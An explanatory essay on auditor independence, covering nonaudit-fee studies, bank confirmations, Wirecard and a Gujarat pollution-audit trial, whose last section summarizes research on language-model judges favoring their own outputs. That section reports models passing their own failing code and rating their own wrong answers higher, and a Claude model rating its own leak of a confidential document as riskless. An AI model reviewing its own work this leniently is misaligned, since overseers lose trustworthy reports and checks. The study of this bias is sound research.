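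DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) used a measure closer to the auditor's own conduct: whether the auditor issued a going-concern opinion. An audit report must include this warning when the auditor has substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. Clients dislike these warnings, which can frighten lenders, so an auditor who fears losing fees has a reason to leave one out. Among financially distressed companies, the researchers found no significant link between nonaudit fees and the likelihood of a warning. They thought that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

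*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that had restated their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that had not, separating the fees they paid their auditors by type of service. Companies that paid more for the design of financial information systems, or for internal auditing, were not significantly more likely to restate. Fees for unspecified services had some association with restatements. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work restated less often.

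More recent research looks at the audit firm's attention as well as its income. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer studied audit offices that put more overall emphasis on nonaudit services. Roddel (2020) reports that audit quality suffers in certain cases, which the researchers attribute to distraction. If they are right, a client that buys only an audit could still get a worse audit because the office is busy selling consulting to others. A ban on selling other services to audit clients would not prevent that.

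Another Notre Dame study, described in Accounting Today's *Audit firms goof more after lowering fees and providing non-audit services*, found more misstatements among clients of audit firms that turned to nonaudit services when pressed to lower their audit fees. But the American Accounting Association's *Offices With More Non-CPA Staff Boast Higher Quality Audits* (2020) reports nearly the opposite for the Big Four firms. The studies may both be right, because non-CPA staff can include specialists who help with audits as well as consultants.

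### Why more data have not settled it

Companies choose what to buy from their auditors, and the ones that buy a lot differ from the rest. Suppose 100 companies are growing fast and 100 are steady, and 10% of the growing companies and 4% of the steady ones have a misstatement, whoever audits them. If 80 growing companies and 20 steady ones buy consulting from their auditors, 8.8% of the buyers will have a misstatement, compared with 5.2% of the others, so the consulting will look harmful even though it did no harm.

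Researchers can measure growth and adjust for it, but it is harder to adjust for a chief executive's honesty or a finance department's competence. The same problem affects results that favor selling other services. Companies that buy tax advice from their auditors may restate their accounts less often because the advice improves the audit, or because careful companies buy more advice.

The measures of audit quality also miss a lot. Discretionary accruals are the accruals that a statistical model fails to explain, so they include the model's own errors. Restatements count only mistakes that somebody found. Going-concern opinions are a more direct measure, but they apply only to companies in trouble and mostly test whether the auditor is willing to deliver bad news.

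The bans then left researchers with much less variation to study. Nonaudit services made up 18% of the fees that public companies paid their auditors in 2021, according to *Auditor Independence*. These are now permitted services, such as tax work and audits of employee benefit plans. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* notes that most earlier research on consulting looks at permitted services sold to audit clients. Finding that these services are harmless would not show that the banned ones were.

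### What other work can teach an auditor

Auditors have long argued that doing other work for a client improves their audits, because they learn things an audit alone might not reveal. Accounting researchers call this "knowledge spillover". Suppose Marlow's auditor also prepares its sales-tax returns and has to look up when each order was delivered. She would see that the big December order left in January, even if she had not planned to test it.

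The O'Malley Panel found some support for the spillover argument when it had experienced auditors review a sample of audits by the largest firms. The reviewers found no case in which nonaudit services had made the audit less effective, and they thought the services had helped in about a quarter of the audits where the firm provided them. This is more direct evidence than accruals, because the reviewers examined the audits themselves. But they belonged to the same profession and would have had trouble spotting an error that the original auditor had never noticed or written down. The lower restatement rate among buyers of tax services also fits the spillover argument, though the reservation about careful companies still applies.

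Enron's audit committee believed that Andersen's other work for the company improved its audits. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, saw a significant benefit in Andersen's day-to-day involvement and its help in designing complex transactions from the start. Enron called the combination of external audit, internal audit and consulting an "integrated audit". Experts at the Senate hearing condemned the idea because it let Andersen audit its own work, and one called it "terrible".

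Both sides had a point, because Andersen's jobs did not all carry the same risk. An auditor who prepares a tax return from Marlow's delivery records learns facts that someone else recorded, and can compare them with the ledger. An auditor who chooses how to account for a sale also learns about it, but then has their own decision to defend. The spillover argument is therefore strongest for work that shows the auditor more of the client's records and weakest for work that adds to them. Bookkeeping does both, so it is hard to predict whether a CPA who keeps Marlow's ledger will find more errors overall.

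### What separation would cost a small company

Suppose Marlow's auditor would charge $4,000 to draft its financial statements, and a separate accountant would charge $7,000 because they would have to learn the business first. The extra $3,000 is 3% of Marlow's true profit of $100,000. A company with a profit of $100 million could pay an extra $300,000, a hundred times as much, and lose only 0.3% of its profit.

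Hiring separate firms for audits and other services has other drawbacks. A small town may have only one suitable firm, and two accountants have to find time for the same client in the same busy season. The audit might also become more expensive. Witnesses told the SEC that some firms priced audits low, even at a loss, to win consulting work, and a firm that cannot sell consulting has no such reason to offer a discount.

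In the previous section's example, auditors missed about 27 material errors when they drafted the statements of 1,000 companies themselves, and about 22 when an equally skilled outsider drafted them. The difference before rounding is 5.5 errors. If every company borrows as much as Marlow and each missed error costs a bank $250,000, separating drafting from auditing would save the banks about $1,400 per company, which is less than half of the $3,000 it costs.

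The answer changes if the auditors also keep the ledgers. Suppose they make the same 80 ledger errors the bookkeepers made, plus 10 drafting errors of their own. At the 79% rate at which authors fail to catch and report their own errors, they would leave about 71 of the 90 unreported. Separating bookkeeping and drafting from the audit would then save the banks about $12,400 per company.

These numbers depend on invented rates, and an auditor would probably make fewer ledger errors than a part-time bookkeeper. They also leave out that Marlow would pay for the separation while its bank would get most of the benefit, unless the bank lowered the interest rate in return. A small company can therefore have good reason to resist a rule whether or not it is worthwhile overall.

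### How little the fee studies reveal about authorship

Fees are a poor measure of how much of the accounts an auditor wrote. An audit firm could charge a client $5 million for advice on choosing a warehouse site without writing any of the client's accounts. Marlow's auditor could write all of its financial statements for $4,000. A study that adds up fees would rank the first auditor as far more compromised, although only the second has to check her own work.

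The public-company data include almost no cases of auditors keeping their clients' books, because the SEC already restricted this before the 2000 rule. Private companies can have their auditors do it, but they seldom publish what they pay them. Norway is an exception, and Hope and Langli (2010) used its records to study auditors of private companies. They found no evidence that auditors who earned higher fees were less willing to issue going-concern opinions. This is useful evidence about fees from small clients, but the study did not test whether the auditor had drafted the accounts.

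The closest evidence on auditors judging their own work is probably Kinney and colleagues' result for financial information systems. An auditor who designs such a system later has to judge the figures it produces. If this did serious damage, we would expect more restatements among companies that bought these services, but Kinney and colleagues found no significant increase.

However, restatements are an especially weak test of whether auditors miss their own errors. If an auditor misses an error because she still holds the belief that caused it, the error may stay in the accounts for years without a restatement. Companies whose auditors were worst at spotting their own mistakes could therefore have no restatements.

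A better test would compare private companies whose auditors draft their accounts with similar companies that use a separate accountant. Another firm would re-examine both groups' accounts without knowing who had drafted them, and count the errors the original auditors had missed. The companies would still have chosen their own arrangements, unless the researchers could assign them at random. But the count would include errors that nobody had previously found, and the study would compare auditors by whether they drafted the accounts rather than by their fees.

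## What an auditor who wrote nothing still needs

An auditor who wrote none of Marlow's books can still approve false accounts. She might check them only against papers that Marlow itself produced. She might find an error and keep quiet because Ruth Marlow decides whether to hire her again. She might also do poor work that nobody reviews. Separating the author from the checker solves none of these problems, so auditors also need evidence from outside the client, some freedom from the client's control over their pay, and someone who checks their work.

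### Evidence that the client did not make

Suppose Marlow's ledger shows $140,000 in a savings account. The auditor could ask Ruth Marlow about it, look at the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, read a bank statement that Ruth Marlow forwards, or write to the bank. If she invented the money, she could make the first three agree with the ledger, so checking all three would tell the auditor little more than checking one.

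The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence for public companies, ranks evidence partly by where it comes from. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else, and originals are more reliable than copies. Asking the company's staff is not enough on its own to conclude that a control works.

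AU-C 500, the equivalent for private companies, is now less mechanical. According to the AICPA (2023), its premise since SAS 142 rewrote it has been that the auditor should evaluate information "notwithstanding the source". The source still affects how accurate or biased the information is likely to be. But a haulier's invoices, filled in a week late, may be less reliable evidence of the December order than a carefully kept dispatch log at Marlow. Even reliable evidence can fail to settle what the auditor needs to know, since the builder can confirm his debt in writing and still not pay it.

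### Writing to the bank

Safari Books Online's *AU-C 505 External Confirmations* reproduces the standard's definition of an external confirmation as audit evidence that a third party gives the auditor in a direct written response. Most of the procedure exists to keep that response direct by keeping the client out of the exchange.

To confirm the savings account, the auditor decides for herself which of Marlow's bank accounts to ask about, since Ruth Marlow could steer her away from a doubtful one. She also finds the bank's address herself, because an address from Ruth Marlow might lead to an accomplice. The bank will want its customer's permission to disclose anything, so Ruth Marlow signs an authorization, but the auditor sends the request. She asks for the balance on December 31 and usually for any loans too, because an owner who overstates her cash may also have left out a debt.

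The bank replies directly to the auditor. If Ruth Marlow handles the reply first, it no longer counts as a confirmation, because she could have changed it. The PCAOB's confirmation standard (Federal Register, 2023) also emphasizes that the auditor must keep control of the process.

Suppose the bank reports $128,000. AU-C 505 calls the $12,000 difference an exception, and it may have an innocent explanation. On December 31, Marlow might have recorded a customer's check that the bank didn't credit until January 3. The auditor looks for that deposit in the January statement before accepting that explanation. If the bank doesn't reply, she asks again and then looks for other evidence.

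Ruth Marlow might refuse to let the auditor write to the bank. According to ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, the international rules then require the auditor to ask why, test whether the reason is valid, consider whether the refusal points to fraud, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If the refusal is unreasonable, the auditor must also consider what it means for the audit opinion and tell the people who oversee management. At Marlow, that is Ruth Marlow herself, so the threat of a modified opinion is probably the only part of this that would put any pressure on her.

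A cheaper kind of confirmation asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees with the figure. Silence can mean that the recipient agrees or that they threw the letter away. If the auditor writes to 200 customers, 10 of the balances are wrong, and only 4 of those 10 customers answer, she will count 196 silent customers as agreeing even though 6 of them have wrong balances. The PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient evidence on their own. The AUASB's Australian version of the international standard allows auditors to rely on them alone in narrow conditions, including a large number of small, similar balances and a very low expected rate of exceptions.

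Marlow's auditor does not yet have to write to the bank. US standards for private companies require auditors to confirm money that customers owe, with exceptions, but not cash. The AICPA's SAS 150, issued in 2026, adds a requirement to confirm cash that third parties hold, also with exceptions. The standard applies to periods ending on or after December 15, 2028, according to RSM's *AICPA issues new auditing standard on confirmations*.

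### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist. EY had audited the company for roughly a decade and had approved its accounts year after year, but whether EY had written any of those accounts was not the central issue in the case.

Wirecard said that it earned much of its profit through partner companies in Asia and that a trustee held the resulting cash, supposedly at a bank in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines. According to a June 2020 Financial Times report, EY did not ask the Singapore bank directly about the balances when it audited Wirecard's accounts for 2016 to 2018. It relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

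The trustee's letter was weak evidence, though an auditor in a hurry might treat it as outside evidence because the trustee was, at least on paper, an outsider. Wirecard had brought the trustee in, and the letter described money that was supposed to be at a bank. Only the bank could confirm whether the money was there. The screenshots were weaker still. AS 1105 did not govern Wirecard's audits, but it now requires an auditor who receives such a file from a company to find out how the company obtained and handled it. The auditor must also test whether the company altered the file, or test the controls that would have prevented this.

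In April 2020 KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate press allegations, reported that it could not verify the balances. In June the two Philippine banks stated that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents showing its deposits were false. EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts.

EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving several parties in different countries, and argued that even a robust audit may not uncover such collusion. This defense has some merit, because one of the Philippine banks suspected that one of its employees had forged a certificate, and an auditor who wrote to the bank could have received a false answer from a dishonest employee. The defense is less convincing for the years when, according to the newspaper, EY did not ask the bank.

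Germany's audit regulator, APAS, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The missing money was more than 3,000 times the firm's fine, so the ban was probably the heavier penalty.

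### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Marlow's bank relies on an auditor whom Ruth Marlow chose, pays and can replace. Banning auditors from doing a client's bookkeeping or consulting doesn't change that arrangement. Researchers can rarely test what would happen without it, because companies everywhere hire their own auditors. The best experiment studied auditors who measure pollution.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor. The rules already barred auditors from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose certification for a false report. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about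 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the regulator in 473 factories. About half the factories, picked at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees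 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors had reported 7% of factories over the limit, and the colleges found 59%.

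Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of d × r, the share of problems that an auditor both finds and reports. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were over the limit but auditors reported about 16% as over, so they reported about a third of the violations. Under the new system they reported about 86%. None of these auditors had run the factories or written their records. By this measure, auditors who depended on the client for their pay still did only slightly better than the 21% in the invented example of an accountant checking her own books.

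Several audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. So differences in skill between firms cannot explain the result. The new incentives may have raised both d and r. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurement never finds the violation, and one who wants to keep the client has a reason not to report it.

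The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the average reduction came from extremely high readings at a few factories under the old system, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11.

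The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. For instance, if the factory still picks its auditor, auditors can still win business by being known for leniency, and occasional repeat measurements do little to change that. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which is some separate evidence of its effect, but the researchers had not randomized that change.

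Financial audits are also harder to check than pollution audits, because a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later but can't measure whether it was reasonable in January to expect the builder to pay. The same reform would probably improve the work of accountants in the United States by less, since they have more to fear from lawsuits and the auditors in Gujarat were often making numbers up. The trial is better evidence about deliberate misreporting than about the unnoticed bias that worried Bazerman and colleagues. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to other sectors.

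Still, the trial suggests that limiting how long an auditor may serve a client is a weak remedy by itself, since Gujarat already had such a limit. Three former SEC chairmen testified for mandatory auditor rotation when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress left it out. The Act did make a committee of a listed company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

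At Marlow, the bank could choose and pay the auditor. She would then answer to someone who loses money when the accounts are wrong. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment were somewhat stricter when they imagined working for an investor. But a company with three lenders would need three audits unless the lenders agreed to share one, and they would presumably charge more interest to cover the cost.

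### Reviewing the audit before and after the opinion

A public-company audit must have an engagement quality review, in which a second qualified person, usually another partner in the firm, reviews the team's main judgments and approves the report before the firm issues it. The reviewer cannot be part of the audit team. At most firms, the reviewer also cannot have led the audit in either of the previous two years, because they would be reviewing their own earlier judgments. For private companies, the firm generally decides which audits are risky enough to need such a review.

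The reviewer reads the file and questions the team, but does not write to the bank. She could notice that a file contains a trustee's letter but nothing from the bank that is supposed to hold the money. If the file contains a convincing forgery, she will probably accept it, as the team did. She also usually works for the firm that would lose the client.

The PCAOB examines audits from outside the firm, after the firm has issued its opinion. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the files and question the teams. Part I.A of the inspection report lists the most serious findings, which are audits where the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Across all the firms inspected, 39% of the audits examined in 2024 had such a deficiency,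 down from 46% in 2023, according to the American Accounting Association (2025).

An audit opinion can lack support and still be right, so these rates can be consistent with the accuracy that Doxey and colleagues found. If 10% of accounts are misstated, an auditor who signs everything without examining the books will be right 90% of the time. The PCAOB also chooses many of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The deficiency rate measures how often firms fell short in their work, which matters most to investors who own shares in a misstated company.

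### The outside evaluator that the PCAOB dropped

Inspectors see only a fraction of a firm's audits, so the PCAOB also regulates how firms supervise themselves. Its new standard, QC 1000, requires a firm to identify what could make its audits go wrong, set policies to prevent it, and evaluate every year whether the system works. The SEC approved it three to two in September 2024, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner who voted against it, agreed that deficiency rates were troublingly high but thought the standard still needed work.

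The PCAOB then postponed the standard by a year and, under a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, softened it. The SEC approved the changes on November 2, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the standard takes effect on December 15.

Some of the changes the PCAOB (2026) lists mainly reduce paperwork. Firms may choose the date of their annual evaluation and keep the records for five years instead of seven. Firms that do no audits under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a system for them. Another change limits when a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit must look for similar ones in its other audits. It now has to do so only if the deficiency left, or could have left, a conclusion without enough evidence, or if it led, or could lead, to a wrong overall conclusion. Forgetting to confirm a large bank balance would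 still trigger the search, but a lesser lapse would not, even if every team in the firm was making it.

The most disputed change concerns the annual evaluation, in which a firm grades a system it designed itself. The 2024 version required the largest firms to have at least one independent outsider assess the main judgments behind that grade. The SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards* defended this requirement as a "second pair of impartial eyes". It applied to firms that audit more than 100 public companies, which in 2023 meant 14 of more than 1,600 registered firms. The PCAOB has now abolished the role, before any firm had to fill it.

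Audit firms and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had opposed the evaluator, partly because it went beyond what the PCAOB had proposed in 2022. Some firms also reported trouble finding qualified people, according to Ho in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. Logothetis argued that the evaluator would have a reason to preserve the relationship instead of challenging the firm, because the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the evaluator and could remove them. He thought a real safeguard would need someone else to control the appointment and the pay, which would be hard to arrange for private firms. Investors and companies can still ask for an outside review if they think it is worth the money.

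Jeffrey Mahoney, writing for the PCAOB's investor advisers, wanted to keep the evaluator because he considered some form of independent challenge critical. He thought the PCAOB had underestimated the benefits by ignoring the spread of private-equity money into accounting firms, which adds to the commercial pressure on them. He also thought it had overestimated the costs by basing them partly on the pay of S&P 500 directors, although the evaluator's job was much narrower.

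George Botic, a member of the PCAOB's board, voted for the package but was disappointed by this part of it. The board had considered keeping the evaluator only for the five firms that audit more than 500 public companies, and he doubted that they would struggle with the cost. He thought nobody could measure the costs and benefits with much confidence, so the economic analysis didn't clearly justify abolishing the role, and hadn't conclusively justified creating it either.

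The results from Gujarat partly support Logothetis, since auditors whom the factories hired and paid concealed most violations. But his objection applies equally to ordinary audits, which companies pay for, and few people consider those worthless. An evaluator who depended on the firm could still have noticed an honest mistake in its self-assessment. Keeping the role at the five largest firms for a few years would have cost little compared with their revenue, and it would have shown whether such evaluators ever disagree with the firms that hire them.

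None of this applies to Marlow's auditor, because the PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and brokerage firms. CPA firms that audit private companies undergo peer review instead, in which an accountant from another firm examines a sample of their work, normally every three years. The firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer.

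## Whether language models favor their own work

An audit firm's peer reviewer comes from another firm, but when an AI model writes a report or a computer program, the reviewer is often the same model. Although it has no fee to lose, it could still judge its own work too leniently. Researchers have tested this on medical answers, computer code, image captions and story ideas. Most found some favoritism, though they disagree about how much of it depends on who did the work.

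### How one model reviews another's work

A developer can have a language model review a piece of work by sending it the work with instructions for judging it. Suppose an AI model, the author model, drafts the note in Marlow's accounts about the builder who is late paying his $60,000. A reviewer model, which researchers usually call a "judge", can then choose between this note and an alternative, score the note from 1 to 10, or mark it against pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether it states the amount.

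Developers often use the same model to write answers and to review them. People are too slow to check thousands of answers, and a developer who has picked the best model for writing will probably want it for reviewing too. Programmers also ask coding agents, which are models that write and run code with little supervision, to check their own changes before anyone accepts them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that reviewing in the same conversation is also simple to set up and saves computing costs.

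Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. To measure it, researchers have to assess the output's quality independently of the model's rating.

### Why choosing one's own answer proves little

Suppose models A and B each draft notes for 100 companies. Experienced accountants, who don't know which model wrote which note, prefer A's for 70 companies and B's for 30. When the models review the notes, A picks its own for the same 70 companies and B picks its own for 40. Only B shows self-preference, because it chose at least ten of its own notes that the accountants thought were worse. A chose its own notes more often, but only where the accountants also preferred them.

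*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much differences in answer quality can distort measures of favoritism. The study covered four families of models (a family is a set of related models from one developer) and collected 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. Models reviewed text from their own family but never text they had written themselves. The obvious measure of favoritism compares a reviewer's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen favored its family by 16 percentage points and Yi hardly at all, but Qwen's answers were also the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

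The researchers then kept the answers fixed and compared the reviewers. Yi's answers got 49.7% support from the Yi reviewer and 42.1% from the other three, a gap of 7.6 points. Qwen's answers had the same gap. All four families favored their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

### The same answer in front of different reviewers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made the same kind of comparison with newer models and 620 real questions from US physicians. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order without the models' names.

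On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight favored their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference.

Counting wins would have been misleading here too. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other reviewers also ranked its answers first. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the competing ones, yet placed them 0.73 places higher than the other reviewers did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other reviewers did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it scored all answers strictly.

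The researchers reported their results before physicians had finished checking the rankings. The study therefore shows that models rate their own answers more highly than other models do, but not that they rate them too highly. If a model's training leads it to recommend a certain drug, it will probably also rank an answer recommending that drug near the top, and it could be right about the drug when the other seven models are wrong.

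Models that process images show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve of them caption 4,500 images and score the captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for reviewer leniency and caption quality, they found that all twelve models favored their own captions. Some also favored captions from models in the same family, perhaps because developers had reused components and training data within the family. The bias is measured in standard deviations, so the results show how far a reviewer stands out from the rest but not how many points the favoritism adds.

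### When a program can check the answer

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programmatic checks, such as whether a text contains commas or a piece of code passes a test, to find out when a reviewer was wrong. They counted how often each of twelve models passed work that had failed, then divided each model's rate for its own work by its rate for unrelated models' work. A reviewer that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 5% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 2.

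On programming tests, the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. A ratio of 20 could mean 40% against 2% or 4% against 0.2%, so it isn't necessarily alarming. GPT-5 was also the most accurate reviewer, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

A strong programmer's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers also compared work of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands. It was zero in the easiest band, perhaps because GPT-5 failed few tests there.

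Other results were weaker. When the criteria were simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve models had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. Two models passed their own failing code slightly less often than they passed other models' failing code.

Pombal and colleagues also used a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, taking the majority vote of five models as the reference. After adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness, they found that it scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than the vote did. A difference of that size could change the ranking of closely matched models.

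### When the reviewer cannot solve the problem either

A model that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. It will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, but it might just as easily have chosen a wrong answer it didn't write. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with a control for this.

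Researchers took questions on which the reviewing model had given a wrong or inferior answer and measured the probability that it would choose that answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with an equally bad one from a different model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

On math problems, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 28%, about 2 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. It had seemed biased only because it judged those problems poorly. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 54%, 20 points higher than for other models' wrong answers, so much of its bias was real. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model. The remaining 10.4% was concentrated in certain tasks and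 tended to be higher in larger models.

Most of these were 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently. The control matters less to a developer who only wants errors caught, because the reviewer approved wrong answers either way. But it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, because hiding the author's identity will not help a reviewer that cannot solve the problem.

### Recognizing the style or agreeing with the answer

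Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in 2024 that models favor their own text partly because they can recognize it. They found that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on news summaries with the new control, the effect disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries.

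Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the recognition explanation by disguising who wrote each answer. Five models answered reading-comprehension questions with known correct answers, gave their reasons, and then chose between their own answer and another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the model's own answer was wrong. Models were more likely to favor a wrong answer if they had identified it as their own in a separate test (correlation 0.63).

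Another model then replaced two words of the reviewer's answer with synonyms. This made the reviewers worse at recognizing their own answers and less likely to favor them when they were wrong. The changes had much less effect when the same models reviewed answers by others, so the synonyms probably had not just made the answers worse.

The researchers then had each reviewer rewrite the competing answer in the reviewer's own style to remove the remaining clues, but self-preference rose again. With no difference in style, the reviewers chose the answer whose content matched their own conclusion. Similarly, a CPA who misunderstands when a sale counts would still approve her own ledger if someone retyped it in another format.

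Familiar wording may lead a model to favor a text even when it doesn't recognize the author. Awuni and colleagues found that reviewing models gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability, on average, when the text came from their own model family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured favoritism by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that familiarity caused the favoritism.

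### What happens when a label names the author

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements, such as characters or events, from a list of 200. The models then scored all 300 selections on a 7-point scale without knowing who had made them. Each model had recognizable tastes, since a simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

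Most models gave their own selections higher scores, but other reviewers also gave good selections higher scores. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the reviewers, the researchers found a self-preference of 0.003 points, which is effectively zero. That figure excludes two of the ten models, which gave nearly everything the same few scores. Including them raises it to 0.18 points, although another analysis of all ten found no significant effect.

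The researchers then labeled some selections as the reviewer's own and others as another language model's, and half of these labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made it. Six of the ten models both raised their scores for selections labeled "own" and lowered them for those labeled "other".

A second test used research proposals. The "own" label again raised the overall scores but lowered the feasibility scores.

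### Why the results differ

These studies held different things constant, and that accounts for much of their disagreement.

| Study | What it compared | Program or answer key? | Author shown? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Different reviewers of the same answer | No | No, then by name | Own answers ranked 1.22 places higher |
| Pombal and colleagues | Wrongly passed work, own and unrelated | For code and simple instructions | No | Strong for some models, weak or absent for others |
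| Roytburg and colleagues | The reviewer's wrong answer and another's | For some tasks | No | 10.4% of apparent self-preference remained |
| Chae and colleagues | Selections, adjusted for quality | No | No, then as "own" or "other" | About zero without labels, 0.43 points with them |

Ansari and colleagues compared how different reviewers ranked the same answer. A model with unusual views about medicine will appear to favor itself in this comparison, because its views shape both its answers and its rankings. Roytburg and colleagues compared how the same reviewer judged different answers, so errors the reviewer would make about anyone's work are not counted as favoritism. The same model could easily show a large bias in the first study and almost none in the second.

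Chae and colleagues' reviewers also had much less material to judge. A list of 20 items has fewer signs of who wrote it than several paragraphs of medical advice, and it contains no reasoning for a reviewer to agree with. Their result shows that models don't always favor their own choices, but it does not rule out that they favor their own prose.

The label results also seem to conflict. When Ansari and colleagues named the model behind every answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. But a product name such as GPT-5.6 Sol is a different cue from the words "your own". A model may not connect the name with itself, and the name may carry a reputation. Chae and colleagues avoided real names for this reason.

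### Reviewing an earlier turn in the same conversation

Chat models process a conversation as a series of turns, with markers separating the user's turns from the model's. A developer who wants a model to review code it wrote can therefore paste the code into a user message in a new conversation, or ask for the review in the original conversation. The second method is closer to an auditor reviewing records they wrote, because the code is marked as the model's own work.

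Khullar and colleagues compared the two arrangements across ten models. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for bugs in real software and rated how likely the fixes were to be correct, and the researchers tested which ones worked. Given one working fix and one failing fix, a reviewer in a new conversation rated the working one higher about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. In these two cases, ratings rose mainly for fixes that did not work.

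Some of the differences were extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when asked in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. In one test with insecure code, the reviewing models were five times as likely to approve the code when it was presented as their own. Letting a model reason more before it answered did not consistently reduce the bias.

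The bias was strongest when the model had written the work itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes written by GPT-5, it separated good from bad 99% of the time, even if the researchers placed them in Claude's own turn. Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples from other sources, and these tests may overstate how well it reviews its own work.

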